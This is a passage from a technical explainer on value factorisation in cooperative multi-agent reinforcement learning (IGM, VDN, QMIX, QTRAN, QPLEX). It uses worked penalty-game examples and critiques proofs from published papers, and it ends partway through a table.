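Q(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + ... + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Each agent's action affects only its own term in the sum, so the sum is largest exactly when every agent takes a greedy action, meaning one that maximizes its own utility. The set version of IGM therefore holds, even with ties.

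Because the terms in the sum have equal weight, each training update corrects the utility of every chosen action by the same amount, whichever agent caused the error. Averaged over many joint actions, these corrections produce the sum that best fits the data.

### Monotone functions

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) observed in *QMIX* that IGM does not require a sum. The joint value can be any function f(q_1, ..., q_N) that never decreases when one utility increases, where q_i is the utility of agent i's action.

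Agents can move from any joint action to the greedy one by switching to their greedy actions one at a time. No switch lowers the utility of the agent that switches, so no switch lowers the joint value. The greedy joint action therefore has a value at least as high as that of any other joint action.

If f is strictly increasing, the set version of IGM holds too. A joint action in which any agent acts non-greedily cannot maximize the joint value, because switching that agent to a greedy action would raise it.

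If f has flat stretches, the agents' choice is still one of the best joint actions, but there may be others. Suppose the joint value is the smaller of two utilities. Agent 1 has utilities of 2 for A and 1 for B, and agent 2 has 1 for A and 0 for B. The agents choose (A, A), which has a joint value of 1. But (B, A) also has a joint value of 1, even though B is not greedy for agent 1, so the set of best joint actions differs from the set of greedy choices. This does no harm in practice, since the agents still get the highest joint value and the learning target needs only that value.

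Papers are often imprecise on this point. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) state as a theorem in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the two sides of the IGM equation are equal whenever f never decreases. This is correct if argmax means any one of the best actions, as in Amato's wording that the agents' choice is "also an argmax" of the joint value. Baisero and colleagues define IGM using sets of best actions, but they describe QMIX with the weaker condition that f never decreases, which does not guarantee their version of the property.

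### How QMIX keeps the function monotone

QMIX computes f with a small neural network, called the mixing network. With one hidden layer it has the form

f(q) = w · ELU(W q + b) + c

where q is the list of utilities, W and w are weights, and b and c are constants called biases. The weights are never negative, so a higher utility can only raise the inputs to the hidden layer. ELU is an increasing function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into e^x − 1. The last step adds up the results, again with non-negative weights. Since no step can turn an increase into a decrease, f is monotone. The biases can have any sign, because they shift the result without changing the direction in which it responds to a utility.

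ReLU, a common alternative to ELU, replaces every negative number with zero. Rashid and colleagues avoided it in the mixing network because non-negative weights tend to keep negative inputs negative. ReLU would then output zero regardless of the utilities, and the agents would receive no corrections.

The weights and biases come from other networks, called hypernetworks, which take the true state as input. Each hypernetwork that produces weights ends with an absolute value, which makes the weights non-negative. If the state shows that one predator is far from any prey, for example, the hypernetworks can give that predator's utility a weight close to zero. They cannot make the weight negative, so the predator's greedy action stays the same.

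Hypernetworks let the joint value depend on the state in any way. Feeding the state into the mixing network alongside the utilities would also force the joint value to be monotone in every feature of the state, so it could never fall when that feature rose. The team needs the state only during training.

A network of the form above cannot approximate every monotone function, although Rashid and colleagues write that a wide enough mixing network can. ELU never becomes less steep as its input rises, so raising one agent's utility adds at least as much to the joint value when a teammate's utility is higher. Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 if at least one of them chooses B, and 0 otherwise. This reward is monotone because B is never worse than A. But switching to B adds 1 when the other agent chooses A and nothing when it chooses B, so the network cannot fit these rewards closely, however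 many hidden units it has.

Changing the learning target does not extend the range of functions a method can represent either. SMIX(λ), a variant of QMIX with a different target, keeps the non-negative weights, so its joint value is still monotone. Rashid and colleagues (2020) point out that it can represent exactly the same functions as QMIX, although its designers claimed that it can represent more.

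### Testing whether a joint value fits

In an additive function, the gain from switching one agent's action is the same whatever the other agents do. A game that pays 1 only when both agents choose B fails this test:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 1 |

If agent 1 switches from A to B, it gains 1 when agent 2 plays B and nothing when agent 2 plays A. No sum of utilities can produce both differences.

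A monotone function can represent a game whose payoff is 1 for (B, B) and 0 for every other pair. If each agent has a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, then f = max(0, q_1 + q_2 − 1) gives exactly these payoffs. The function must be flat in places because each agent's utility must be higher for B than for A, yet switching from A to B makes no difference when the other agent plays A. A strictly increasing function can only approximate the game, for instance by assigning 0.01 to the two mismatched pairs.

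The restriction to sums is severe in large teams. With ten agents and ten actions each, an additive function at one joint history has only 91 free parameters for 10^10 joint actions. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes VDN as covering only first-order interactions, the effects that each agent has by itself. This makes each agent's contribution easy to see. The paper calls QMIX's mixing function a black box because it can combine the agents' effects but does not show which combinations matter.

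At a given joint history, a joint value is a monotone function of some utilities exactly when no agent's ranking of two actions reverses as its teammates change their actions. A ranking reverses if one action is strictly better than the other for some choice of teammates' actions and strictly worse for a different choice. The size of the gain from switching actions can still vary with what the teammates do.

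A monotone function cannot represent a reversal. One of the two actions must have a utility at least as high as the other's, so a monotone function can never give it a lower joint value, whatever the teammates do. Conversely, if there are no reversals, each agent's actions can be ranked from worst to best regardless of the teammates' actions. If these ranks are used as utilities, the joint value never falls when a rank rises.

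The penalty game fails the test because A is better than B for agent 1 when agent 2 plays A, but worse when agent 2 plays B. So no monotone function, including any sum, can represent the payoffs. Yet utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy IGM for this game, so monotonicity, though sufficient for IGM, is not necessary.

Rashid and colleagues gave a rule of thumb in 2018 that QMIX cannot exactly represent a joint value if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The rule is correct except when there are ties, but it misses some cases. A monotone function also cannot represent the joint value exactly if the other agents' actions reverse the order of an agent's second-best and third-best actions, even if that agent's best action never changes.

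### What the two methods learn in the penalty game

When a method cannot represent the payoffs, training moves it towards a compromise. If every joint action appears equally often in the data and the algorithm minimises the squared error, the best additive fit for a joint action is its row average plus its column average, minus the average of the whole table.

In the penalty game, agent 1's row averages are (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 for A, and (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4 for B and for C. The columns have the same averages, and the whole table averages −4.44. The fitted value of (A, A) is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, the lowest of the nine fitted values, although (A, A) has the highest payoff. Both agents therefore choose B or C and earn 0.

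Independent learners whose teammates act at random make the same choice, so training the agents together has not helped here. With uniform data, VDN would choose A only if the reward for (A, A) were greater than 12. VDN's fit would change if some joint actions appeared more often than others.

Son and colleagues trained both methods on the game for 20,000 steps, with agents that always acted at random. Their results are close to what the calculation predicts for VDN:

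| Joint action | Payoff | Best additive fit | VDN learned | QMIX learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| Exactly one A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| No A | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

VDN's greedy joint action was (C, B) and QMIX's was (B, C), so both teams earned 0. QMIX's value estimate for its chosen joint action was much more accurate, at 0.03 compared with −3.02 for VDN.

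The values in the QMIX column are almost exactly the closest fit a monotone function can achieve if A ranks last for both agents. Such a function cannot give (A, A) a higher value than any of the four joint actions with exactly one A. The closest fit therefore gives all five their average payoff, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8, and the other four their correct payoff of 0.

However, another monotone function fits better than this one, whose total squared error is 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. If both agents instead rank A first, a monotone function can give (A, A) its correct value of 8 and every other joint action a value of −6. The error is then 8 × 6² = 288, and the agents choose (A, A) and earn 8. A mixing network with a single hidden ReLU unit and non-negative weights can represent this function.

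Son and colleagues used fully random exploration so that their comparison would reflect only which functions each method can express. This worked for VDN, because the best additive fit ranks A last. But QMIX can express a better fit than the one training found, and that better fit leads to the right choice. A likely reason training missed it is that A has the lowest average payoff, so early corrections push its utility below the others. Small adjustments then improve the fit with A ranked last, and reaching the better fit would mean passing through worse ones.

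### How often a poor fit leads to a poor choice

Agents using a monotone function can still choose the best joint action when the true joint value is not monotone. In one example from Rashid and colleagues, two agents receive a reward of 2 for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 for a mismatch. These rewards are not monotone because each agent's better action depends on the other's choice: A is better against A, and B is better against B. The best monotone fit gives 8 to (B, B) and 4/3 to each of the other three joint actions, so the agents still choose (B, B), and its estimated value is correct.

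Son and colleagues tested how common this is on 310 random games, each with two agents and three actions per agent. They compared VDN and QMIX with their own method, QTRAN, which uses penalties during training instead of a restricted mixing function. QTRAN found the best joint action in every game.

| Outcome | Games |
|---|---|
| VDN and QMIX both matched QTRAN | 114 |
| VDN and QMIX did equally well, but worse than QTRAN | 177 |
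| QMIX did better than VDN | 14 |
| VDN did better than QMIX | 5 |

Both methods therefore missed the best joint action in at least 57% of the games. But they found it in 37%, even though hardly any of these games can have been monotone. Only 1,512 of the 362,880 ways to order nine different payoffs in such a table pass the test, or 1 in 240, so one or two of 310 random games would be expected to pass. Essentially none would be additive. Picking joint actions at random would have found the best one in about 34 games, or 11%.

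The methods do better than chance because a high payoff raises the averages of its row and column. An agent that ranks actions by their average payoff often picks the right one, unless low payoffs in the same row or column outweigh the high one, as in the penalty game.

Additivity is a stronger restriction than monotonicity because every sum is monotone. Son and colleagues take the 14 games against 5 as support for this, but the experiment adds little evidence. The two methods differed in only 19 games, and if each were equally likely to win such a game, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

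### When the choice is right but the value is wrong

QMIX's wider range matters more when a task has several steps, because the learning target uses the value of the best next joint action. Rashid and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a two-step game. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games the agents will play next, and agent 2's action has no effect. The first game gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The second gives 0 for (A, A), 1 when their actions differ and 8 for (B, B).

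The second game is monotone, since B is always better than A for both agents. It is not additive, because switching to B gains 1 if the other agent plays A and 7 if it plays B. The best additive fit under uniform data gives (B, B) a value of 6.5 instead of 8. That is still the highest fitted value, so agents using VDN would choose (B, B) if they reached this game.

They don't get there, because 6.5 is less than 7. With full exploration and γ = 0.99, the two methods learned these values:

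| | Correct value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, B) in the second game | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| Choosing the first game | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| Choosing the second game | 7.92 | 6.35 | 7.92 |

The VDN team chose the first game and earned 7, while the QMIX team earned 8. Both teams' utilities satisfied IGM at every step. The VDN team chose the wrong game because its estimate of the value of (B, B) was wrong, and the learning target carried that error back to the first step.

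Rashid and colleagues also tested simplified versions of QMIX. A version with a hidden layer but no access to the state learned a value of 8.02 for (B, B) and made the right first choice. A version without the hidden layer, which computes a weighted sum with state-dependent weights, learned 6.58 and made the wrong one. So in this game QMIX needed the curved mixing function that the hidden layer provides, but not the state. In simulated StarCraft battles with two types of unit, it needed both the hidden layer and the state to perform well.

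The 2020 paper extended the comparison to random one-step games with two to four agents and two to four actions each. The best payoff was always 10, and the others were random numbers below 10. QMIX's estimates of the highest value were considerably closer to 10 than VDN's. One-step games isolate this estimate, which enters the learning target, but they cannot show how errors in it affect later learning.

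### When a sum is exact

In some tasks, a sum represents the joint value exactly. Sunehag and colleagues motivated VDN with the case in which the team's reward is a sum of rewards that each depend on one agent's observation and action. The joint value is then the sum of the agents' expected future rewards. However, each agent's expected future rewards may still depend on what the other agents see and do, since they can affect that agent's future.

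Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out when this dependence disappears. In their model, each agent i has a local state s_i, and the reward is r_1(s_1, a_1) + r_2(s_2, a_2). The agents follow a fixed joint policy. Let P be the table of probabilities for moving from the current states and actions of both agents to their next states and actions. Chen and Peng call the agents separable if

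P = x_1 P_1^(1) ⊗ P_2^(1) + ... + x_K P_1^(K) ⊗ P_2^(K)

Here P_1^(j) and P_2^(j) are transition tables for the individual agents, and ⊗ means the two agents move independently, so their probabilities multiply. The weights x_1 to x_K add to 1, though some may be negative. If no such expression exists, Chen and Peng call the agents entangled, borrowing the term from a similar definition in quantum physics.

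If the agents are separable, the joint value of the policy is exactly Q_1(s_1, a_1) + Q_2(s_2, a_2). To find the probability that agent 1 reaches a given next state and action, we sum over everything agent 2 might do. Agent 2's probabilities add up to 1 in each term and drop out, so the result depends only on agent 1's current state and action. The same is true at every later step, so agent 1's expected future reward also depends only on its current state and action.

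Agents can be separable even when their actions are linked. Suppose a ride-hailing platform assigns each order to one of two drivers by flipping a coin. Exactly one driver works at a time, so their actions are closely linked. But P is an equal mixture of two cases, one for each driver working, and the drivers move independently within each case, so the joint value is an exact sum. If the platform instead sends the nearest driver, the drivers are entangled, because one driver's chance of getting work depends on where the other is.

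A sum can be exact even without separability. If all rewards are zero, for example, it is exact however the agents move. Chen and Peng prove that separability is necessary if the sum must be exact for every choice of local rewards and each agent's term depends only on that agent's own reward function. VDN is less restricted because it trains all the utilities on the team's reward. Chen and Peng give an example of entangled agents for whom this more general kind of sum is exact.

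For entangled agents, they bound the error of the sum by

4γE(R_1 + R_2) / (1 − γ)²

where R_i is the largest size of agent i's reward, and E measures how far P is from the nearest separable table. The bound is often loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per agent and E = 0.01, it allows an error of 7.2, when the joint value itself is at most 20. With γ = 0.99 it allows 792, although the joint value cannot exceed 200.

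Their result for large teams is more useful. An index policy gives each agent a score based on its own state and activates the agents with the highest scores. For a widely used class of these policies, they prove that the error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so the error per agent shrinks as the team grows. This may help explain why sums of drivers' values have worked well for the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft.

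These results concern the value of a fixed policy, so a sum can be exact for a policy that is far from the best. The exact result also assumes that the reward splits into one part per agent. The rewards in the penalty game and the predators' task do not split this way.

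## Can the property be enforced by penalties during training?

VDN and QMIX guarantee IGM by restricting the joint value, so neither can represent the payoffs of the penalty game. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, leaves the joint value unrestricted. It learns the utilities separately and adds penalties to the training loss when the actions that maximize the utilities do not also maximize the joint value.

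### QTRAN's condition

QTRAN trains three neural networks. The first estimates the joint value Q(h, a), the second gives the utilities, and the third gives a correction V(h) that depends on the joint history but not on the actions.

Call the sum of the utilities plus V(h) the corrected sum, and let ā be the agents' greedy joint action. QTRAN's condition has two parts:

- at ā, the corrected sum equals Q(h, ā);
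- at every other joint action a, the corrected sum is at least Q(h, a).

The proof that this is sufficient takes three lines:

Q(h, ā) = Q_1(h_1, ā_1) + ... + Q_N(h_N, ā_N) + V(h)
≥ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + ... + Q_N(h_N, a_N) + V(h)
≥ Q(h, a)

The first line is the equality in the condition. The second holds because each agent's greedy action maximises its own utility, and the third is the inequality in the condition. So no joint action has a higher joint value than ā.

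In the penalty game, utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B and C meet the condition with V = 6. The corrected sum is 8 at (A, A), 7 when exactly one agent plays A, and 6 when neither does. The payoffs of −12 are compatible with the condition because the corrected sum only has to be at least that high.

The proof shows only that ā is one of the best joint actions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) defines IGM in this weaker way and uses QTRAN's condition, alongside those of VDN and QMIX, to train teams for environments that may differ from the training environment. The set version of IGM also follows if the equality holds at every combination of greedy actions, because any other joint action includes a non-greedy action and so has a strictly lower corrected sum.

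### Is the condition also necessary?

Utilities can satisfy IGM without meeting the condition. If both agents in the penalty game have a utility of 10 for A and 0 for B and C, they still choose (A, A). But V must then be 8 − 20 = −12, so the corrected sum at (B, B) is −12, below the payoff of 0.

Son and colleagues claim that the condition is necessary once the utilities may be multiplied by positive numbers and shifted by constants. Their proof multiplies all utilities by a small positive number α and adjusts V to keep the equality at ā. As α shrinks, the corrected sum at every joint action approaches Q(h, ā), so the inequality must eventually hold if every other joint action has a lower joint value. In the example, α = 0.4 is small enough. The utilities become 4 and 0, and the corrected sum at (B, B) rises to exactly 0.

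The proof assumes a unique best joint action. In the film game, where two agents earn 1 for choosing the same film, suppose both agents have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. They choose (A, A), which is one of the two best joint actions. But the corrected sum at (B, B) is 1 − 2α, which is below the payoff of 1 for every positive α. These utilities don't satisfy the set version of IGM, so they aren't a counterexample under that version. The proof then works even with ties, because every best joint action consists of greedy actions and shrinking the utilities leaves its corrected sum unchanged.

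The same α must also work at every joint history. If there are finitely many, one can take the smallest α required at any of them, but if there are infinitely many, the gap between the best and second-best joint actions may become arbitrarily small, and there may be no single α small enough for all of them.

Baisero and colleagues object that Son and colleagues show only that one suitable rescaling exists, not that every rescaling works. This matters for describing the full class of functions with the property, because the condition excludes valid pairings, such as utilities of 10 and 0 with the penalty game's payoffs. It matters less for choosing actions, because utilities of 4 and 0 rank the actions the same way, so the agents behave identically.

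### What the correction can fix

V accounts for partial observation. Son and colleagues prove that V can be zero if every agent sees the whole situation, because the utilities can then include the overall level of the joint value.

With partial observation this may be impossible. Suppose two coins are tossed before the penalty game, each agent sees one of them, and all nine payoffs are 10 higher if the coins match. The best joint action is always (A, A), worth 18 if the coins match and 8 if they don't. Without V, the agents' utilities for A would have to add up to 18 for heads-heads and for tails-tails, and to 8 for each mixed result. No utilities can do this, because the two matching totals and the two mixed totals are sums of the same four utilities, but the first pair adds up to 36 and the second to 16. Adding a correction V that is 10 higher when the coins match removes the contradiction.

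V cannot help if the agents' actions should be ranked differently in states the agents cannot tell apart. Son and colleagues gave an example in their 2020 paper on QTRAN++, an improved version of their method. Two agents choose A or B without seeing which of two equally likely states they are in. In the first state the team earns 4, minus 2 for each agent that chooses B. In the second it earns 1 for each agent that chooses B.

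A sum of utilities fits either state exactly, but the best joint action is (A, A) in the first and (B, B) in the second. Suppose the joint value and V both take the state as input, and both agents rank A first. The corrected sum is then highest at (A, A), but in the second state it must be 0 there and at least 2 at (B, B). No V can satisfy these conditions, because V adds the same amount to every joint action. Every other ranking also fails in at least one state.

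Separate agents do best by always choosing (A, A), which earns 2 on average. A joint value that depends only on the joint history would average over the two states and also be highest at (A, A), so suitable utilities would exist for it.

### The three losses

QTRAN turns the condition into a training objective with three parts. In the formulas below, S(h, a) is the corrected sum, and Q̂ is the joint value, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number when it computes the update.

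| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss | [Q(h, a) − target]² | Make the joint value predict future reward |
| Equality loss | [S(h, ā) − Q̂(h, ā)]² | Match the two functions at the greedy joint action |
| Inequality loss | min[S(h, a) − Q̂(h, a), 0]² | Raise the corrected sum where it is too low |

The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the three losses. The value loss and the inequality loss use the joint action that the agents took. The equality loss uses ā regardless of what the agents did, because waiting for exploring agents to take exactly that joint action would require too many samples.

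The penalty game shows how the losses can correct a bad ranking. Suppose the joint value already matches the payoffs, but each agent has a utility of 0 for A and 1 for both B and C, and V is −2. The corrected sum at (B, B) is 0, so the equality loss is zero. At (A, A), the corrected sum is −2, which is 10 below the payoff, so the inequality loss is 100. Reducing that loss raises both agents' utilities for A.

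When only one agent plays A, the corrected sum is −1, which is above the payoff of −12, so the inequality loss is zero and does not push the utility of A back down. VDN's squared error would push it down.

The last two losses hold the joint value fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss of 100 by lowering the joint value of (A, A) from 8 towards −2, which would underestimate the reward. Son and colleagues say they fix the joint value for stability, since the aim is to find utilities for a given joint value.

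### What QTRAN learns in the penalty game

Son and colleagues trained QTRAN with the same 20,000 steps of random play that they used for VDN and QMIX. They set V to zero because the agents can observe everything in the game. Agent 1 learned utilities of 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C, while agent 2 learned 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29 for the same actions. Both therefore choose A and earn 8.

| Joint action | Payoff | Learned joint value | Sum of utilities |
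|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| (A, B) | −12 | −12.02 | 6.13 |
| (B, A) | −12 | −12.00 | 2.10 |
| (B, B) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| (C, C) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The joint value almost exactly matches the payoff everywhere, but the sum of utilities is accurate only at (A, A) and where neither agent plays A. At (B, A) the sum is 2.10, about 14 above the payoff. It also ranks (B, A) above (B, B), although (B, B) pays 12 more. The sum is an upper bound that equals the joint value at the best joint action, so it is useful for choosing that action but not for predicting reward. This is why QTRAN computes its learning targets from the separate joint value.

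### A stricter version

The inequality allows the corrected sum to be almost flat. Son and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which two agents have 21 actions each and the payoffs have a narrow peak of 10 and a much broader one of 5. QTRAN found the higher peak, but its corrected sum was only slightly lower at other joint actions. When the values are this close, small errors can change the greedy action.

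The second version, QTRAN-alt, replaces the inequality with a stricter condition on the gap between the corrected sum and the joint value. For any agent and any fixed choice of the others' actions, the smallest gap over that agent's own actions must be zero. In a two-agent game, this means no gap is negative and every row and column of the table of gaps contains a zero.

The utilities learned in the penalty game come close to meeting this condition. The smallest gap is 0.23 in agent 1's row for B and 0.05 in its row for C, and lowering agent 1's utilities for these actions by those amounts makes the condition hold. The sum at (B, A) then falls only from 2.10 to 1.87, still far above −12. Son and colleagues write that the stricter condition makes the corrected sum track the joint value even at problematic joint actions, but here it leaves the largest errors almost unchanged. However, in the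 game with 21 actions, QTRAN-alt separated the best joint action from the others more clearly.

Son and colleagues also claim that utilities meeting the stricter condition exist whenever the joint value can be split. Their proof lowers individual utilities until the required gaps close. This works for two agents, but with three or more, lowering a utility to close one gap can make another gap negative.

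A small game gives a counterexample. Three agents each choose A or B. The team earns 0 if all choose A, −1 if exactly one chooses B, −10 if exactly two do, and −1 if all three do. Utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy IGM. The corrected sum must be at least −1 when all choose B, so the drops in the three agents' utilities from A to B can total at most 1. The corrected sum is then also at least −1 when exactly two agents choose B, which is at least 9 above the −10 the team earns.

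Suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. One of agent 3's two actions must give a gap of zero. It cannot be B, because two agents would then be choosing B, so it must be A, which requires d_2 = 1. The same argument gives d_1 = 1 and d_3 = 1. The total is then 3, but it can be at most 1, so no utilities meet the stricter condition in this game.

QTRAN-alt also needs more computation, because for every agent it must evaluate the joint value at each of that agent's possible actions. It learned faster than the basic version in the predator tasks but did worse in StarCraft tests that Son and colleagues later cited. They built QTRAN++ on the basic version.

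### TVDO and QFree

Two methods from 2023 use related penalties, and their papers claim conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for IGM. *TVDO* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) keeps the form of QTRAN's condition but replaces V with a term E, which is a number ρ times the largest amount by which any agent's chosen action falls short of its greedy one. It presents not having to rescale the utilities as an advantage over QTRAN.

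The claim that the condition is necessary is wrong. At the greedy joint action every agent's shortfall is zero, so E is zero and the joint value must equal the plain sum of the utilities. Adding 1 to all of one agent's utilities changes no agent's choice but breaks this equality. In the game with two coins, no utilities can meet the condition at every joint history, even though (A, A) is always best. In their proof of necessity, Hu and colleagues derive the inequality but not the equality.

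The condition also adds little. Hu and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound for ρ, and the two coincide once the equality at ā holds. Substituting this shared value for ρ reduces the inequality to Q(h, ā) ≥ Q(h, a), which means only that no joint action has a higher value than the greedy one. Their training loss squares the whole expression at every joint action, so it also penalises positive gaps, which the theorem permits.

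*QFree* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines its condition using the joint advantage, which is the value of a joint action minus the value of the best one. The advantage must be zero at the agents' greedy joint action and at most zero elsewhere. The second part is true by definition, so this condition also requires only that the greedy joint action be a best one.

QFree's condition is equivalent to IGM if the best joint action is unique. The proof assumes this by treating every other advantage as strictly negative. If several joint actions tie for best, the condition matches only the weaker definition that Qu and colleagues use. In the film game, for example, utilities that rank A first meet the condition even though (B, B) is as good as (A, A).

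In QFree, a network computes the joint advantage but doesn't guarantee that it meets the condition, so penalties have to enforce it. The printed formula for one of them, min[A, 0]², penalises negative advantages, which the condition allows. The accompanying text describes a penalty on positive advantages, which would be max[A, 0]². In tests on three StarCraft maps, removing the penalties lowered the average win rate, and some runs then won no battles. In a penalty game where the joint action (A, A) gives a reward of 1 instead of 8, both QFree and QTRAN learned all nine payoffs.

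### When the condition holds only approximately

Training reduces penalties but rarely brings them to exactly zero. If QTRAN's equality and inequalities are each off by at most δ, the three-line proof still gives

Q(h, ā) ≥ Q(h, a) − 2δ

for every joint action a. The agents then choose a joint action whose learned value is within 2δ of the highest. In the penalty game with an accurate joint value, errors below 4 would be small enough to guarantee (A, A).

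However, the average loss can be low even when some errors are large. In the earlier example, the corrected sum at (A, A) was 10 too low. If both agents prefer B and explore with an epsilon of 0.1, they play (A, A) about once in 900 steps. The squared error of 100 therefore adds only about 0.11 to the average loss, although it is the one error that keeps the agents from the best joint action.

Agents can also lose a correct ranking during training. Suppose both agents have a utility of 8 for A and 7 for B and C, with V = 0 and an accurate joint value. They choose (A, A), where the corrected sum is 16 instead of 8. The equality loss lowers both utilities for A, along with V. If all three fall at the same rate, the corrected sum is still 13 when A's utilities reach 7, so they keep falling and B or C becomes the greedy action. The inequality loss does not lower the other utilities meanwhile,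 because a corrected sum that is too high does not violate the inequality. Until the ranking recovers, the learning targets use the wrong next joint action.

Son and colleagues identified this lack of downward pressure on other joint actions as a reason for QTRAN's poor results in complex tasks. QTRAN++ adds a penalty when the corrected sum at another joint action exceeds the joint value at ā. It also lets the joint value and the utilities adjust to each other, instead of holding the joint value fixed. This makes them easier to reconcile, but the joint value no longer learns from rewards alone. Even with these changes, Son and colleagues say only that the utilities can "approximately" recover the joint value's best action once training has reduced the losses enough.

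## What form do all functions with the property take?

QTRAN's penalties rarely reach zero, and its condition excludes some utilities that do satisfy IGM. A formula that covers every valid pairing of utilities and joint values, and no invalid ones, would avoid both problems. Such a formula exists, and it is easiest to find by working with advantages. An advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one:

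u_i = Q_i(h_i, a_i) − max_a′ Q_i(h_i, a′)

Adv(h, a) = Q(h, a) − max_a′ Q(h, a′)

The first maximum runs over agent i's own actions, and the second over joint actions. An advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the penalty game, the joint advantage is 0 for (A, A), −20 if exactly one agent plays A, and −8 if neither does.

In these terms, the set version of IGM becomes:

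Adv(h, a) = 0 exactly when u_1 = u_2 = ... = u_N = 0

The joint actions with a joint advantage of zero are the best joint actions. The joint actions for which every u_i is zero are the combinations of the agents' greedy actions. IGM requires these two sets to be the same.

The condition fixes only which joint actions have zero advantage. The advantage of any other joint action can be any negative number, and the best joint action can have any value. Additive and monotone functions also restrict how the values of the other joint actions compare, which IGM does not require.

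### How QPLEX builds the property in

QPLEX was the first method to use this freedom. Wang and colleagues adapted it from the dueling network, a single-agent design that splits a value into a best value and an advantage, and applied that split to each agent and to the team.

To compute the joint value of a joint action, QPLEX first splits each agent's utility into its highest utility v_i and its advantage u_i. It then rescales both with a positive weight w_i(h) and adds a constant b_i(h) to the first part. Finally, it adds everything up, giving each agent's advantage a second positive weight λ_i(h, a):

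Q(h, a) = Σ_i [ w_i(h) v_i + b_i(h) ] + Σ_i λ_i(h, a) w_i(h) u_i

The first sum does not depend on the joint action. In the second, each agent's advantage is zero if the agent acts greedily and negative otherwise. Because all the weights are positive, the second sum is zero when every agent acts greedily and negative when any agent does not. The formula therefore satisfies IGM whatever positive weights the networks produce.

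QPLEX can represent non-monotone functions because its weights λ_i depend on the whole joint action. The same shortfall in one agent's utility can lower the joint value by a lot or very little, depending on what its teammates do. If every λ_i equals 1, QPLEX reduces to Qatten, an earlier method that computes a weighted sum of utilities. When Wang and colleagues trained both on the penalty game with uniform data, Qatten gave (A, A) a value of −6.2, the same as the best additive fit. QPLEX learned 8.0 for (A, A), between −12.2 and −12.1 when exactly one agent played A, and 0.0 otherwise.

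An attention module computes each λ_i as a sum of terms called heads, each the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 and a third positive number. Rounding or an absolute value could make a weight exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues add 10^−10 to keep it positive. The team needs none of these networks after training, as with QMIX.

### A gap in the stated constraints

Wang and colleagues wrote the advantage condition as a list of constraints and claimed that the list is equivalent to IGM:

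- at every best joint action, the joint advantage and each agent's advantage are zero;
- at every other joint action, the joint advantage is negative and no agent's advantage is positive.

Most of the conditions in this list are true by definition. The only real requirement is that every best joint action consist of the agents' greedy actions. Baisero and colleagues noticed that the list omits the converse requirement, that every combination of greedy actions be a best joint action.

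The list therefore accepts utilities of 0 for all three actions in the penalty game, although these utilities do not satisfy IGM.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Baisero and colleagues give an example with two agents who each choose 0 or 1. All individual advantages are zero, and the joint advantage is −(a_1 − a_2)². This is the film game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. The example also meets the conditions on the list, although no utilities can satisfy the set version of IGM for this game.

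In their proof, Wang and colleagues skip the missing requirement, stating that it "has been encoded" in the other equations. The mistake is in the list of constraints and does not affect QPLEX itself, whose architecture is stricter than the list. Its joint advantage is a weighted sum of the agents' advantages, so it must be zero when they all are.

### One formula for the whole class

Baisero and colleagues reduce the formula to three parts:

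Q(h, a) = w(h, a) f(u_1, ..., u_N) + b(h)

Here w is any positive function of the joint history and joint action, and b is any function of the joint history. The function f is zero if all the advantages are zero, and negative otherwise. The sum of the advantages is one such function.

Every joint value of this form satisfies IGM. If all agents act greedily, f is zero and the joint value is b(h). If at least one agent does not, f is negative and w is positive, so the joint value is below b(h). The best joint actions are therefore exactly the combinations of greedy actions.

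Conversely, every pairing of utilities and joint values that satisfies IGM has this form. Take any such pairing and any suitable f, and set

b(h) = max_a′ Q(h, a′)

w(h, a) = Adv(h, a) / f(u_1, ..., u_N) wherever f is not zero

If some agent acts non-greedily, f is negative. IGM makes the joint advantage negative too, so w is positive, as the formula requires. Multiplying w by f gives the joint advantage, and adding b gives the original joint value. If all agents act greedily, f is zero, so w can be any positive number and the formula gives b(h). This is the correct value because IGM makes the greedy joint action optimal.

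The formula is therefore IGM-complete, meaning it covers all valid pairings and no others. This holds for every choice of f, including one that equals −1 whenever at least one agent acts non-greedily. With that choice, the joint value is b(h) for a greedy joint action and b(h) − w(h, a) for any other. The utilities then determine only where the maximum is, and w determines how far every other value falls below it.

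For ten agents with ten actions each and a single best joint action, w has 10^10 − 1 free values at one joint history, compared with 91 for an additive function. A neural network can still compute w for one joint action at a time. Finding the best joint action doesn't require searching through these values, because no positive w can change which joint action is best. The value of the best next joint action in the learning target is b(h′).

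### The weights in the penalty game

Suppose both agents have an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, f is the sum of the two advantages, and b is 8. The weights then follow from the payoffs:

| Joint action | Payoff | f | Weight w | 8 + w × f |
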